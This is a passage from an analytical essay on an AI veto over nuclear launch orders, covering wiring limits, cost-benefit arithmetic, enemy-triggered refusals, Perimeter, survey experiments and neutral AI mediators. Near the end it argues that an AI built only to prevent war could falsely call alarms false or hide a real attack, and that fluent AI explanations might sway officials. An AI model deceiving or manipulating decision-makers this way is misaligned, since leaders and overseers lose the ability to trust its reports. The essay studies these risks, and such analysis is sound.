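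The limit therefore has to be in the wiring, and nuclear warheads offer a model. Each modern American warhead has two independent barriers, called stronglinks, which isolate the parts that set off the explosion. One opens only on a signal of human intent, which a person has to enter because the weapon can't store it. The other opens when the warhead follows the right flight path. The flight sensor can't supply the human signal, whatever happens to it.

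An AI veto could follow the same rule. Its only output would be a single line that holds or releases an order, and it would have no means of writing an order or sending a message to the crews. It also should not store the weapons' unlock codes, even to release them when an order passes, because it would then have something that a launch requires. If the line is separate from the codes, a faulty "release" signal could at worst remove the veto and leave the human system as it is now.

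Wiring can't stop the machine from influencing people. If it explains its decisions in fluent paragraphs, it might persuade a hesitant official that a strike is justified. Designers could restrict it to a few fixed messages, such as "only one sensor reports an attack". But the officials who can override it would then know less about why it refused.

### When a veto is worth its errors

Whether the machine does more good than harm depends on how often it catches mistaken orders, how often it blocks justified ones, and how much each outcome matters. Over a year, a veto is worth having if:

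*m* × *d* × *M* > *j* × *f* × *R*

On the left, *m* is the yearly rate of mistaken launch orders, *d* is the share the machine refuses, and *M* is the harm from a mistaken launch. On the right, *j* is the yearly rate of justified orders, *f* is the share the machine refuses, and *R* is the harm from a wrongful refusal.

Suppose the chance of a mistaken order is 0.1% a year and the chance of a justified one is 0.01%. The machine catches 90% of mistaken orders and wrongly refuses 2% of justified ones. All four numbers are invented. The expected yearly benefit is 0.001 × 0.9 × *M*, or 0.0009*M*, and the expected yearly harm is 0.0001 × 0.02 × *R*, or 0.000002*R*. The veto does more harm than good only if *R* is more than 450 times *M*.

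It's hard to imagine a wrongful refusal being 450 times worse than starting a nuclear war by mistake. A country that can't retaliate may suffer further attacks or have to surrender, but retaliation would not undo the first attack. Anyone who also counts deaths in the enemy country might conclude that *R* is smaller than *M*.

The result is much less comfortable under other assumptions.

| Assumptions | The veto loses if *R* is more than |
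|---|---|
| Mistaken orders are ten times as likely as justified ones, and *f* is 2% | 450 × *M* |
| The same, but an enemy can trigger refusals at will, so *f* is 100% | 9 × *M* |
| Justified orders are ten times as likely as mistaken ones, and *f* is 2% | 4.5 × *M* |
| The same, but an enemy can trigger refusals at will, so *f* is 100% | 0.09 × *M* |

Nobody knows which row applies. Data on nuclear crises is scarce, as Messmer points out, so both *d* and *f* are hard to measure. The rates of mistaken and justified orders are matters of opinion. The formula also treats *j* as fixed, although a rival who expected refusals might be more willing to attack.

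A human override can raise the threshold considerably. If officials release 20% of the mistaken orders that the machine holds and 95% of the justified ones, the veto stops 72% of all mistaken orders and only 0.1% of justified ones, and the threshold rises from 450 to 7,200. Even if an enemy can trigger refusals at will, the threshold is 144. But the officials have to be alive, reachable and quick. If an attack leaves them able to release only half of the justified orders, and the enemy can still trigger refusals, the threshold falls to about 14.

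This favours using a veto against first strikes planned over days, when officials have time to examine a refusal. Similarly, presenters at the Federation of American Scientists workshop were less worried about AI output that people had time to check than about output that supported a rapid decision and that nobody could verify. A veto on a launch under attack would fall into the second group.

### Refusals that an enemy causes

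In a war, a capable enemy would try to make the machine refuse at the one moment when a launch order was justified. *f* could therefore be close to 100%, even if the rate of wrongful refusals in testing was only 2%.

Existing locks are open to a crude form of this attack. Someone can disable a weapon by entering enough wrong codes, but has to reach each weapon to do it. An attack on the software of an AI veto might affect every weapon the veto controls, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that such attacks could spread unnoticed because large models are hard to inspect. The Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* announced that cybersecurity would become part of the standards for nuclear safety and control, which it said had not changed substantially since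 1960.

An enemy might be able to block a launch without hacking the AI. If the AI refuses launch orders whenever satellites and radars disagree, jamming a radar before an attack would be enough to make it refuse. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that an AI trusted with nuclear decisions would have to be extremely resistant to manipulated data, which has historically been very hard.

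Designers can reduce the danger by making refusals expire. A sensor disagreement might justify a delay of ten minutes but not of a day, and the veto could end once several independent instruments had detected nuclear explosions on the country's territory. Surviving forces could then retaliate, but it would be too late to launch missiles already destroyed in their silos. This rule would also create a new way to get around the veto, by making the instruments falsely report explosions.

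### One fault in every weapon

A fault in a safety device can also disable a whole force by accident. On his Columbia University page, Bellovin describes the W47, a warhead for American submarine missiles. Engineers put a wire containing boron and cadmium into its core to absorb neutrons and prevent a chain reaction. The wire had to be pulled out to arm the warhead, but after long storage it tended to break as it came out. Until engineers redesigned the warhead, much of the American missile submarine fleet carried weapons with this defect.

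If every command centre runs the same AI model, each copy will have the same weaknesses. Using several different models would help, although the designers would have to decide what happens when the models disagree. If any one model can refuse, the veto will catch more mistaken orders but also block more justified ones. If all of them have to agree on a refusal, a single faulty model can't block a launch, but more mistaken orders will get through.

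Another remedy is to limit the veto to silo missiles, which create most of the pressure to launch on warning. This would reduce the danger from false alarms without putting retaliation by submarines at risk, but it would do much less to stop a president from starting a war on impulse. Blair expects submarines and bombers to be the main attackers in a strike on North Korea, and two submarines could fire about 200 warheads roughly 15 minutes after the order.

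### Mistakes that people and the machine share

The Columbia University page quotes the physicist Sidney Drell's estimate that a single stronglink has less than a one in a thousand chance of failing to protect a warhead in an accident. Reaching the required one in a million therefore takes two stronglinks that fail independently, since 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000. Engineers give each stronglink a different signal pattern so that the two don't fail for the same reason.

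People and an AI that rely on the same sensor data are much less independent. This affects *d*, because the machine receives only the mistaken orders that people have already failed to stop. Suppose researchers test it on 100 mistaken orders, of which 80 have obvious flaws and 20 rest on convincing false data. It catches all 80 obvious ones and 10 of the others, which gives a *d* of 90%. But if officials would have stopped the obvious ones anyway, only the 20 difficult orders reach the machine, and *d* is 50%. The threshold in the first example falls from 450 to 250, and to 5 if an enemy can trigger refusals.

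Such a machine can still be useful if it has evidence the president and his advisers lack, or if it checks something that frightened people tend to overlook. Its designers would have to test it on mistakes that have already fooled competent officers.

### Getting around the lock

Designers of permissive action links worried more about people bypassing the lock than guessing the code, so they buried the locks deep inside the weapons and made tampering destructive. The Department of Defense also bars anyone with secret information on how to bypass the protections from joining a two-person team that could reach a weapon.

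These measures protect weapons from thieves, rogue officers and foreign troops. An AI veto would have to work against the weapons' owner, who has the design drawings, the factory and the authority to order changes. A president who planned a strike months ahead could have the veto system removed first.

An organisation can also defeat a lock without tampering with it. According to Bellovin's page, the secret unlock code at American missile silos was once set to 00000000. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, says that Blair's account of this confuses permissive action links with a separate system for controlling launches. In either case, people who see a safeguard such as a veto as an obstacle to their mission may find a way to make it meaningless.

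The military also had political reasons to dislike the early locks. *When your security is too secure*, a message on a cryptography mailing list, attributes much of the resistance to senior generals who distrusted President Kennedy and thought the locks showed that he distrusted them. The original concern was weapons based abroad. An AI veto would give officers better grounds for feeling distrusted, because its purpose is to check American leaders.

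A veto that its owner can remove still has some value because removing it takes time and other people's help. A president who acts on impulse, or who has ten minutes to respond to a false alarm, has neither. The Department of Defense's nuclear safety rules define "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance. By that standard, a removable veto could count as a safeguard against a hasty launch, though hardly against a determined, planned one.

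### Taking more risks because the machine is there

Leaders who trust a veto might threaten more freely, put forces on higher alert or give orders with less thought. The history of the coded locks offers some support for this worry. According to the Columbia University page, the American military finally accepted them because they gave it greater freedom. In a crisis, commanders could disperse the weapons to protect them from destruction or capture and still control their use. That may have been sensible, but it meant that a safety device changed what people were willing to do with the weapons.

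If the machine blocks a share *d* of mistaken orders, it stops reducing mistaken launches once such orders become 1 ÷ (1 − *d*) times as common. With a *d* of 90%, mistaken orders would have to become ten times as common to cancel the benefit, but with a *d* of 50% they would only have to double. A machine that is less reliable than people believe is therefore dangerous in two ways, because it stops fewer mistaken orders than they expect and a smaller change in behaviour would make mistaken launches more likely than they were without it.

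A soft veto gives leaders a reason to remain careful, because a president whose order has been held has to justify it to the officials who can release it and may prefer to avoid that embarrassment. No one knows how strongly this would influence a president in a crisis.

### The objection from democratic authority

American voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces. An AI veto would let a machine built by unelected engineers overrule him on the most important decision he could make. Whitlark traces the president's control over nuclear use partly to the founders' wish for civilian control of the military. Blair wants more restraints on the president but insists on preserving civilian control. A critic could add that, under the Pentagon's definition of use control, a machine that blocked a genuine presidential order would prevent authorised use.

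One reply is that a democracy can decide which launch orders count as authorised. Congress could pass a law making a first-strike order valid only if the machine approves it, or a president could adopt the rule for himself and his successors. Betts and Waxman would prefer the executive branch to adopt the check they propose, and they expect strong constitutional objections if Congress imposes it. Blair thinks it debatable whether Congress can dictate the chain of command, but he thinks it could press the Pentagon by withholding money for new weapons.

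Current law on AI may leave room for a machine that can only refuse a launch order. In a policy statement for 2025, Congress said that the use of AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. Taken literally, this allows such a machine, but Congress and the people who made the human-in-the-loop promise probably didn't have one in mind.

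Betts and Waxman's stronger argument is that a check can protect the president's authority by giving officers a lawful alternative to disobedience. This argument applies less well to an AI. An attorney general who refuses to certify an order can explain the decision to Congress, and the president can dismiss him. Nobody can hold a model to account in this way, and a refusal that nobody understands might leave officers less sure whom to obey.

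A soft veto that passes the decision to named officials meets much of this objection, because people would still decide and be accountable for the decision. Supporters of a hard veto would have to argue that preventing a mistaken nuclear war justifies an exception to democratic control.

Leaders may reject either kind. An article in AI Frontiers argues that politicians would never surrender their most important decision to a machine, and that authoritarian leaders would be even less willing. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can authorize a launch. The article is about AI that decides on nuclear use, but a leader who won't let a machine make that decision is also unlikely to let one block it, unless he gets something in return.

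## Automated retaliation and what a veto would do to deterrence

A leader deciding whether to accept a veto would also have to consider how rivals would react. Nuclear deterrence depends on a rival believing that an attack will bring a terrible response, and a machine that might block the response could weaken that belief. The Soviet Union took the opposite approach with Perimeter, popularly known as the Dead Hand, which it built to make sure its missiles would launch in retaliation even if an attack killed its leaders.

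### What Perimeter automates

Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, gave the first public account of the system and described a test in November 1984. The Soviet general staff sent a radio station near Moscow a message containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles, which allowed the station to issue a launch order by itself. The station sent the order to a communications rocket, which flew within radio range of missile silos in Kazakhstan and relayed it. A missile there then took off towards a test area in Kamchatka. Blair wrote that in a war such rockets could trigger a massive salvo without help from local crews.

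In *Is the Dead Hand back?*, Podvig (2026) explains that the leadership must issue a "preliminary command" before such an order can go out. It would normally do so only after early warning had detected an attack. The command centres then wait for a launch order. They can issue one themselves only if they lose contact with the leadership and have firm evidence of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on Russian territory. News reports in September 2026 cited an upgraded bunker in the Urals as evidence that Russia had reactivated the system. Podvig, who has studied Russia's nuclear forces for decades, replies that Russia never switched it off.

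Accounts differ on how much the system leaves to people. Blair described a small team that carried out mechanical steps while machines did the rest. One of his sources, the Soviet colonel Valery Yarynich, later clarified that officers in a protected command post made the final decision (Khodorkovsky, 2026, *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*). A 1985 Communist Party memo supports Yarynich. Its author complained that officials were neglecting a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system", so the Soviet Union presumably wasn't operating one.

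Viktor Khalin, a retired general who worked on the recent upgrade, has written that the system can now run with or without a human making the final decision. Podvig thinks this matters less than it seems, because an officer who turns a key whenever a red light comes on does little that a wire between the light and the key couldn't do. He worries more about automating the earlier stage, when someone has to assess the warning and issue the preliminary command. People have caught errors there. The Soviet missile forces' command centre once sent a preliminary command by mistake, but only one missile division raised its readiness, and the others recognised the error.

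Perimeter may also have been a way to restrain Soviet leaders. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a Wired article in which Yarynich and another Russian source say that it was meant to keep leaders from launching too early in a crisis, or "to cool down all these hotheads". A leader who receives a warning of attack and fears losing the ability to respond can issue the preliminary command and wait. No missiles launch if the warning is false, because there are no explosions, but retaliation follows a real attack even if the leader is dead. A veto could have the opposite effect, because a leader who expected it to obstruct retaliation might order a launch sooner.

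### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argue that hypersonic missiles and hard-to-detect cruise missiles may soon leave an American president with six minutes or less to decide how to respond to an attack. They suggest the president could choose responses in advance. An AI system would then detect an attack, pick the approved response that fit it, and direct the forces to carry it out.

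Perimeter is fairly tolerant of false alarms because it waits for a nuclear explosion. The American system wouldn't necessarily wait for one, as Field (2019) points out in *Strangelove redux*. It would act on its own assessment of the incoming weapons, so a false attack as convincing as the one on NORAD's screens in November 1979 could be enough to start a war.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who have both worked on nuclear matters for the government or the military, are less committed to the idea than their title suggests. They list three alternatives: building forces that could better survive a first strike, striking first when intelligence shows an attack is imminent, and deploying missiles close to rivals so that those rivals face the same time pressure. They also admit that an AI can learn the board game Go through repeated play but can't learn nuclear war that way.

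Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Field that a country whose forces can survive an attack can tolerate having less time, since it can always retaliate later. Lowther and McGiffin object that this means accepting many American deaths in the first strike. But a faster launch could save lives only by deterring the attack or by destroying weapons the enemy had not yet fired, since it wouldn't stop missiles already on their way.

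### Does automation make a threat more believable?

Automated retaliation might deter attacks because it takes away leaders' chance to back down. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, since carrying it out invites destruction in return. The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear confrontations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Handing the launch decision to a computer could work in the same way.

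In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this idea on British respondents. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to attack Russian forces there with missiles or strike aircraft, but does not mention nuclear weapons. After answering questions about this version, respondents read another in which Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO ignores the warning. Some read that Putin would make the final decision, and others that an AI system would launch automatically once Russian sensors detected such an attack. In both cases, British and American intelligence confirmed that he had given the order.

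Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times. In September 2023 they surveyed 800 members of the public, and about half read each version of the explicit threat. In February 2024 they surveyed about 1,060 more but left out the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would have the final say. In October 2024 they surveyed 117 members of Parliament, who read both versions in random order.

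An explicit threat had a clear effect with or without automation. In the 2023 survey, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35% to 56%, and support for crossing it fell from 54% to 45%. When a computer rather than Putin was in control, people put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher on average, and 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 11%. In the 2024 public survey, automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on people's willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

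The members of Parliament reacted less strongly.

| Average answer from 117 members of Parliament | No explicit nuclear threat | Explicit, Putin decides | Explicit, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses nuclear weapons if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance that Russia uses nuclear weapons by accident | Not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

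Automation did not significantly change how likely respondents thought deliberate or accidental nuclear use was. But they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat than the one Putin controlled. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that respondents may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

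Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) introduce the findings of *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* by saying that automation made the threats more credible. They found this effect among the public but did not detect it among the politicians, whose views matter more in a crisis.

### From a machine that must strike to one that may refuse

If a threat is stronger when nobody can call it off, it should be weaker when a machine might block it. This is a reasonable worry about a public veto, but the experiments offer only limited support for it, because none of the versions included a machine that could refuse an order, and adding an obstacle to a launch need not have the opposite effect of removing one. Researchers could easily test this directly by telling some respondents that Putin makes the decision but an AI system can block his order.

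The threat in the Estonian scenario, to use nuclear weapons first in order to keep conquered territory, is also unusually hard to believe. A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack on one's own country is much easier to believe, and a veto need not affect it. A veto meant to prevent launches on false warnings could expire once nuclear explosions are confirmed, which is the same evidence Perimeter's officers wait for. An attacker would then know that its first warheads would end the veto.

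A veto limited to first use would not affect retaliation, but it could worry allies. The United States has long suggested that it might use nuclear weapons to defend them, even against a conventional attack. Charles de Gaulle, as president of France, doubted that it would "trade New York for Paris". A machine able to block the order would give allies another reason for doubt. They would have less reason to worry if officials could override the veto, because a war over an ally would probably leave officials time to decide whether to do so.

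A veto weakens deterrence less if a country has submarines, because they can survive an attack and fire later. But they still need an order. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because surviving missiles are useless if nobody can order their launch. If the veto covers every route an order can take, an enemy who can trigger a refusal can also stop the submarines from firing. To prevent this, designers would have to leave one route outside the veto or make sure the veto ended after an attack.

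The countries that would gain most from a veto may be the least willing to adopt one. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) links risky automation to a state's fear of losing its ability to retaliate. A state with that fear would also be reluctant to add anything that could delay a launch, yet it is the kind of state most likely to fire on a false alarm.

### How much doubt a veto can afford

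In the first example of the cost formula, a veto on launch orders did more harm than good only if the harm from a wrongful refusal, *R*, was more than 450 times the harm from a mistaken launch, *M*. That example held the rate of justified orders fixed at 0.01% a year.

Suppose instead that doubts about retaliation embolden rivals, and justified orders become ten times as common, with a 0.1% chance each year. Mistaken orders still have a 0.1% chance, and the machine still refuses 90% of them and 2% of the justified ones. The break-even ratio is then:

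(0.001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.001 × 0.02) = 45

If an enemy can also trigger refusals at will, the 0.02 becomes 1 and the ratio falls to 0.9. The veto would then do more harm than good even if a wrongful refusal were slightly less harmful than a mistaken launch.

| Change in justified orders | Veto loses if *R* is more than | The same, if an enemy can trigger refusals | Extra attacks in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
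| None | 450 × *M* | 9 × *M* | 0 |
| They rise by a fifth | 375 × *M* | 7.5 × *M* | 0.2 |
| They rise tenfold | 45 × *M* | 0.9 × *M* | 9 |

The formula counts the harm from failing to answer an attack but leaves out the harm from the attack itself, which the last column shows. Over 10,000 years, the veto in this example would stop nine mistaken launches. If every justified order answers a real attack, a tenfold rise in such orders would add nine attacks over the same period. If an attack is as bad as a mistaken launch, those attacks would cancel the veto's benefit, even before counting the harm from wrongful refusals.

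No evidence suggests that a veto would have such a large effect. In the 2023 survey, support for crossing Putin's line was a fifth higher without an explicit nuclear threat than with one (54% compared with 45%). If a veto increased attacks by the same proportion, it would add only 0.2 attacks over 10,000 years. Opinions about Estonia are weak evidence about decisions to start a nuclear war, so this is at best a rough indication of scale.

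The starting rates matter more. If the yearly chance of a justified order started at 1%, ten times that of a mistaken one, a one-fifth increase would add 20 attacks over 10,000 years, while the veto would still stop only nine mistaken launches. People who think a deliberate attack is much more likely than an accidental war therefore have good reason to object to even a small loss of deterrence.

An enemy could also plausibly trigger a refusal. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz cite a series of wargames in which many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command chose to do so. A veto that an enemy could set off would be a similar, tempting weakness.

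### Keeping the veto secret

A government could try to avoid weakening deterrence by keeping the veto secret. Soviet officials considered the same choice for automated retaliation in the 1985 memo. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) reports that the proposal discussed in the memo included "a notification to the adversary", since a threat deters only those who know about it. The Soviet Union nonetheless kept Perimeter secret. The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes the journalist Nicholas Thompson, who found that the Soviets feared the Americans would disable the system if they knew of it. He also thought the system was partly meant to deter the Soviets themselves, which did not require the Americans to know.

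A secret veto could likewise protect a country from its own leaders' mistakes. But a rival that didn't know about the veto would have as much reason as before to fear an accidental attack and to keep its own missiles ready to fire. The secret also might not last. Perimeter entered service in January 1985, and Blair described it in the New York Times in October 1993. If news of a veto leaked during a crisis, a rival deciding whether to attack would learn that retaliation might fail.

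Announcing a veto would not reassure a rival much either if the veto's owner could secretly switch it off. A rival that feared an attack would have to plan as if the veto did not exist, but one considering its own attack might still gamble that the veto would block retaliation.

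## An AI that belongs to neither side

A state that cannot trust an AI veto that its rival owns might trust a system that neither state controls alone. This third-party AI could compare both sides' warning data and advise both leaders, or it could hold a veto over either side's launches.

Published proposals to use a neutral AI in nuclear command are hard to find, and the nearest ideas come from other debates. *TASRA* (2023), a survey of society-wide risks from AI, suggests that AI could serve peace by brokering treaties and outlines experiments to develop that skill. In one, an AI assistant called Medi helps two players in a cooperative online game, where one player can see the goal but can't use the controller. In a later version, the players have their own goals, their actions affect each other, and Medi writes suggested messages for them. Medi can also send both players the same message,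 which becomes a contract if both accept. It can only make suggestions, and as a safeguard, nothing binds a player who hasn't agreed. The experiments don't involve nuclear weapons or a veto.

Steinbruner's older essay, *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance*, comes closer to nuclear command, though it doesn't mention AI. He argues that the United States and Russia would be best reassured that neither will fire on a false alarm if they shared all their sensor data in real time and interpreted it simultaneously with the same algorithms. They would also have to be sure that nobody could subvert the system or suddenly cut it off to gain an advantage. A joint AI would be one way to build this. Governments have so far attempted only much more modest versions, run by people.

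### Sharing warning data

The longest-lasting and least ambitious arrangement dates from 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that each would open a nuclear risk reduction centre in its own capital. The centres pass on messages that treaties require. Under a 1988 agreement, for example, each side gives the other at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range missile launch, with the planned launch and impact areas. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would keep giving this notice. The centres have probably lasted because each government staffs its own and decides what to send. But they share no live sensor data, so they can do little about an unexpected warning.

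Advance notice can also fail to reach the right people. In January 1995 a research rocket launched from Norway appeared on Russian radar with the profile of a Trident missile from an American submarine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000). By most accounts Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the radar crews never got the message.

In September 1998, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to share information on missile launches as they happened. Gaps in Russia's warning system made a false alarm there more likely, and people also feared that computers would mishandle the change to the year 2000. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, told Congress that Russian warning screens might go blank, according to Nextgov's *U.S., Russia form Y2K nuke center* (1999). Russia broke off the talks in spring 1999 over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia.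 That September, the two defence ministers signed a statement to set up a temporary centre in Colorado, as Government Executive's *U.S., Russia agree to form Y2K early warning center* (1999) reported.

The centre operated from late December 1999 to mid-January 2000. Each crew had three American officers, three Russian officers and two translators. NORAD supplied the data. Russia refused to contribute electronic data, though its officers in Moscow could pass on information by telephone. According to the Los Angeles Times, the crews were to share seven facts about each launch: its time, starting point and direction, the time and place of impact, the type of booster, and whether there was one missile or several. They detected three Scud missiles that Russia fired at Chechnya, but the missiles flew too short a distance to count under the rules.

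Steinbruner reports that both sides found the experience pleasant. It helped that neither had to do much. The danger came from a computer bug that neither side had planted, the United States supplied the building and the data, and the work lasted only a few weeks. No false alarm occurred, so no leader had to decide whether to believe the centre.

In June 2000 Clinton and Russia's new president, Vladimir Putin, agreed in Moscow on a permanent version, the Joint Data Exchange Center. One aim in the White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) was to minimise the consequences of a false warning of missile attack. The centre would also have stored advance notices of launches, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC)*.

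Each country would have sent finished reports instead of raw sensor data. Steinbruner thought these reports would be too vague to settle a serious alarm. They would have given launch times only to the nearest minute and included no margins of error, so Russian officers would have struggled to compare them with their own data. A commander would have needed to know whether ten or five hundred missiles were coming, but the reports would have shown only that there was more than one.

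The centre never opened. President George W. Bush's administration put the agreement under review in 2001, and by that summer local teenagers were reportedly drinking in the abandoned building. Fox News reported that, three years into the plan, a Pentagon official said Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on the equipment it brought in and to accept liability for the construction. Lawyers were still discussing liability in Moscow in 2008, according to the U.S. State Department's *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008). The two governments could presumably have settled the tax dispute if they had badly wanted the centre, but they were also quarrelling over American missile defences, and Steinbruner describes the Bush administration as less inclined to work with Russia than its predecessor.

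They gave up a real benefit. In The Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes*, Blair, an early supporter of the centre, estimates that the two warning systems would perform 20 to 70% better together than separately. He was thinking particularly of attacks by other countries, about which both partners would want accurate data. But if the United States were attacking Russia, it would be very unlikely to send Moscow an accurate report of its launches. Shared data is least trustworthy when one partner suspects the other, unless neither can tamper with it.

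### A hotline for AI incidents

China and the United States have recently discussed a link for accidents caused by AI. In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals from a long-running dialogue between experts in the two countries. The Straits Times reports that Jiang wants a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. If one country's defensive software responded automatically to suspicious activity, the other might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. The first government could use the hotline to explain that the operation was accidental or unauthorised, or that it was still investigating.

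Jiang also wants to ban AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own. Sisson similarly proposes that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or important infrastructure.

Existing hotlines have a discouraging record. The link between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, according to Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Nobody answered the calls made after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or the collision of two military aircraft near Hainan in 2001. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, says Chinese officials avoid talking to Americans until top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days. An automated link could reply at once, but only with messages that leaders had approved in advance.

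In May 2026, two years after the last official talks, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to begin an official dialogue on AI, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). The industry analyst Paul Triolo thought such talks could set up a way to manage crises, though not an arms control deal, according to the Brookings Institution's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. After another summit in September, Axios reported that Washington had announced a channel for AI incidents. The expert dialogue survived years of bad relations through "mutual interest, not mutual trust", according to the Brookings Institution's *From Geneva* (2026), and the new channel will need to survive in the same way.

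A hotline conveys only what the caller chooses to say, and a government that had ordered a cyberattack would also call it an accident. A third party might do better than a direct call, and two results from mediation theory help show when.

### What a mediator can do without power

A mediator can only make proposals, whereas an arbitrator can enforce a decision. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) finds that under certain conditions a mediator prevents as many wars as an arbitrator.

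In their model, two countries contest something worth 1, and a war would shrink its value to θ. Each country is strong with probability *q* and otherwise weak, and only the country itself knows which. If two equally strong countries fight, each expects to get θ/2. A strong country that fights a weak one expects a larger share, *p*, of what is left. The difficult case is when *p*θ is more than 1/2, because a strong country that knows its rival is weak would rather fight than split the prize equally. This also gives weak countries a reason to pretend to be strong.

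Suppose that θ is 0.8, *p* is 0.875 and *q* is 60%. A war between equals is worth 0.4 to each side. In a war between unequal countries, the strong one expects 0.7 and the weak one 0.1. Each country privately reports its strength to the third party, which then follows its best available strategy.

| What the countries report | Mediator | Arbitrator |
|---|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes an equal split | Imposes an equal split |
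| One strong, one weak | Proposes 70–30 two times in three, and otherwise an equal split | Imposes 63–37 |
| Both strong | Proposes an equal split 44% of the time, and otherwise gives up and war follows | Imposes an equal split 44% of the time, and otherwise gives up and war follows |

A strong country would never freely accept 63% from a rival it knew to be weak, because fighting would get it 70%. The mediator gets round this by sometimes proposing 70–30 and sometimes an equal split, which gives the strong country the same 63% on average. The strong country accepts an equal split because it can't tell what kind of rival it faces. When it receives that proposal, the chance that the rival is weak is one in three, so the expected value of fighting is:

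(1/3 × 0.7) + (2/3 × 0.4) = 0.5

This is exactly what the mediator has offered. The risk that the mediator will give up discourages weak countries from lying. A weak country that claims to be strong gets more from a weak rival but risks war with a strong one. With these numbers, the gain and the loss cancel out.

The chance of war is 20% with either the mediator or the arbitrator. If the countries exchange honest reports directly, the lowest chance they can achieve is 30%, because a strong country then always knows when its rival is weak.

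The result holds only if the mediator keeps the reports secret, favours neither side and has no information of its own. The mediator must also be able to commit to giving up in some cases, even when it could still arrange a peace. Hörner and colleagues find that without that commitment, mediation may be no better than direct talks.

*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) objects that the mediator in all these models is "really an automaton". A human mediator who wanted peace would not keep a commitment to let a war start after learning enough to prevent it. An AI could in principle keep such a commitment, but the governments would have to install a machine that deliberately let some crises turn into wars, and it's hard to imagine anyone approving this for nuclear rivals.

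The model also doesn't describe all-out nuclear war. Since *p* can't exceed 1, a strong country can gain by fighting only if the war leaves more than half of the prize intact. If war would destroy nearly everything, both countries in the model accept an equal split and need no mediator. The result is more relevant to an earlier stage, such as a dispute over territory that might later turn nuclear. It doesn't help anyone judge whether a missile warning is real.

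### Would a leader believe an AI built only for peace?

In Kydd's own model, the third party has information to pass on, which makes it much closer to an AI assessing an alarm. He begins with two attempts at mediation. In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, the American secretary of state Alexander Haig sent an envoy to tell General Galtieri that Britain would fight. This was true, but Galtieri didn't believe it. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade for talks with the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic. Russia warned Milosevic to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms.

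Both mediators advised a leader to give way because his opponent was serious. Haig sympathised with Britain, so he would have wanted Argentina to believe this even if it were false. Russia sympathised with Serbia, so it had no reason to exaggerate NATO's determination. Kydd acknowledges that others dispute how much the invasion threat influenced Milosevic.

A neutral mediator has Haig's problem too. In the model, the mediator has imperfect information about whether the opponent is willing to fight, and the leader hears from the mediator before deciding how much to concede. If the leader believes the opponent will fight, he concedes more, and war becomes less likely. A mediator who cares only about avoiding war therefore has a reason to warn that the opponent will fight, whatever the information shows. The leader knows this and disregards the warning. To be believed, the mediator must care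 enough about the leader's interests to tell him when a smaller concession would probably do.

The argument also applies to an AI built solely to prevent war. A leader is more likely to wait if such an AI tells him an alarm is false, which lowers the chance of war whether or not the AI has evidence for what it says. The exception is when an attack is certainly under way, because the war has already started and hiding the attack can't prevent it. But the AI would rarely be certain in the first minutes. An AI built to minimise deaths could have a reason to hide even a certain attack, since retaliation would kill more people.

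In the severe crisis from the earlier example, a sensor alarm had a 50% chance of being real. An answer of "false" from an independent, honest check with a 1% error rate would lower that chance to 1%, but the same answer from an AI that says "false" to every alarm would leave it at 50%.

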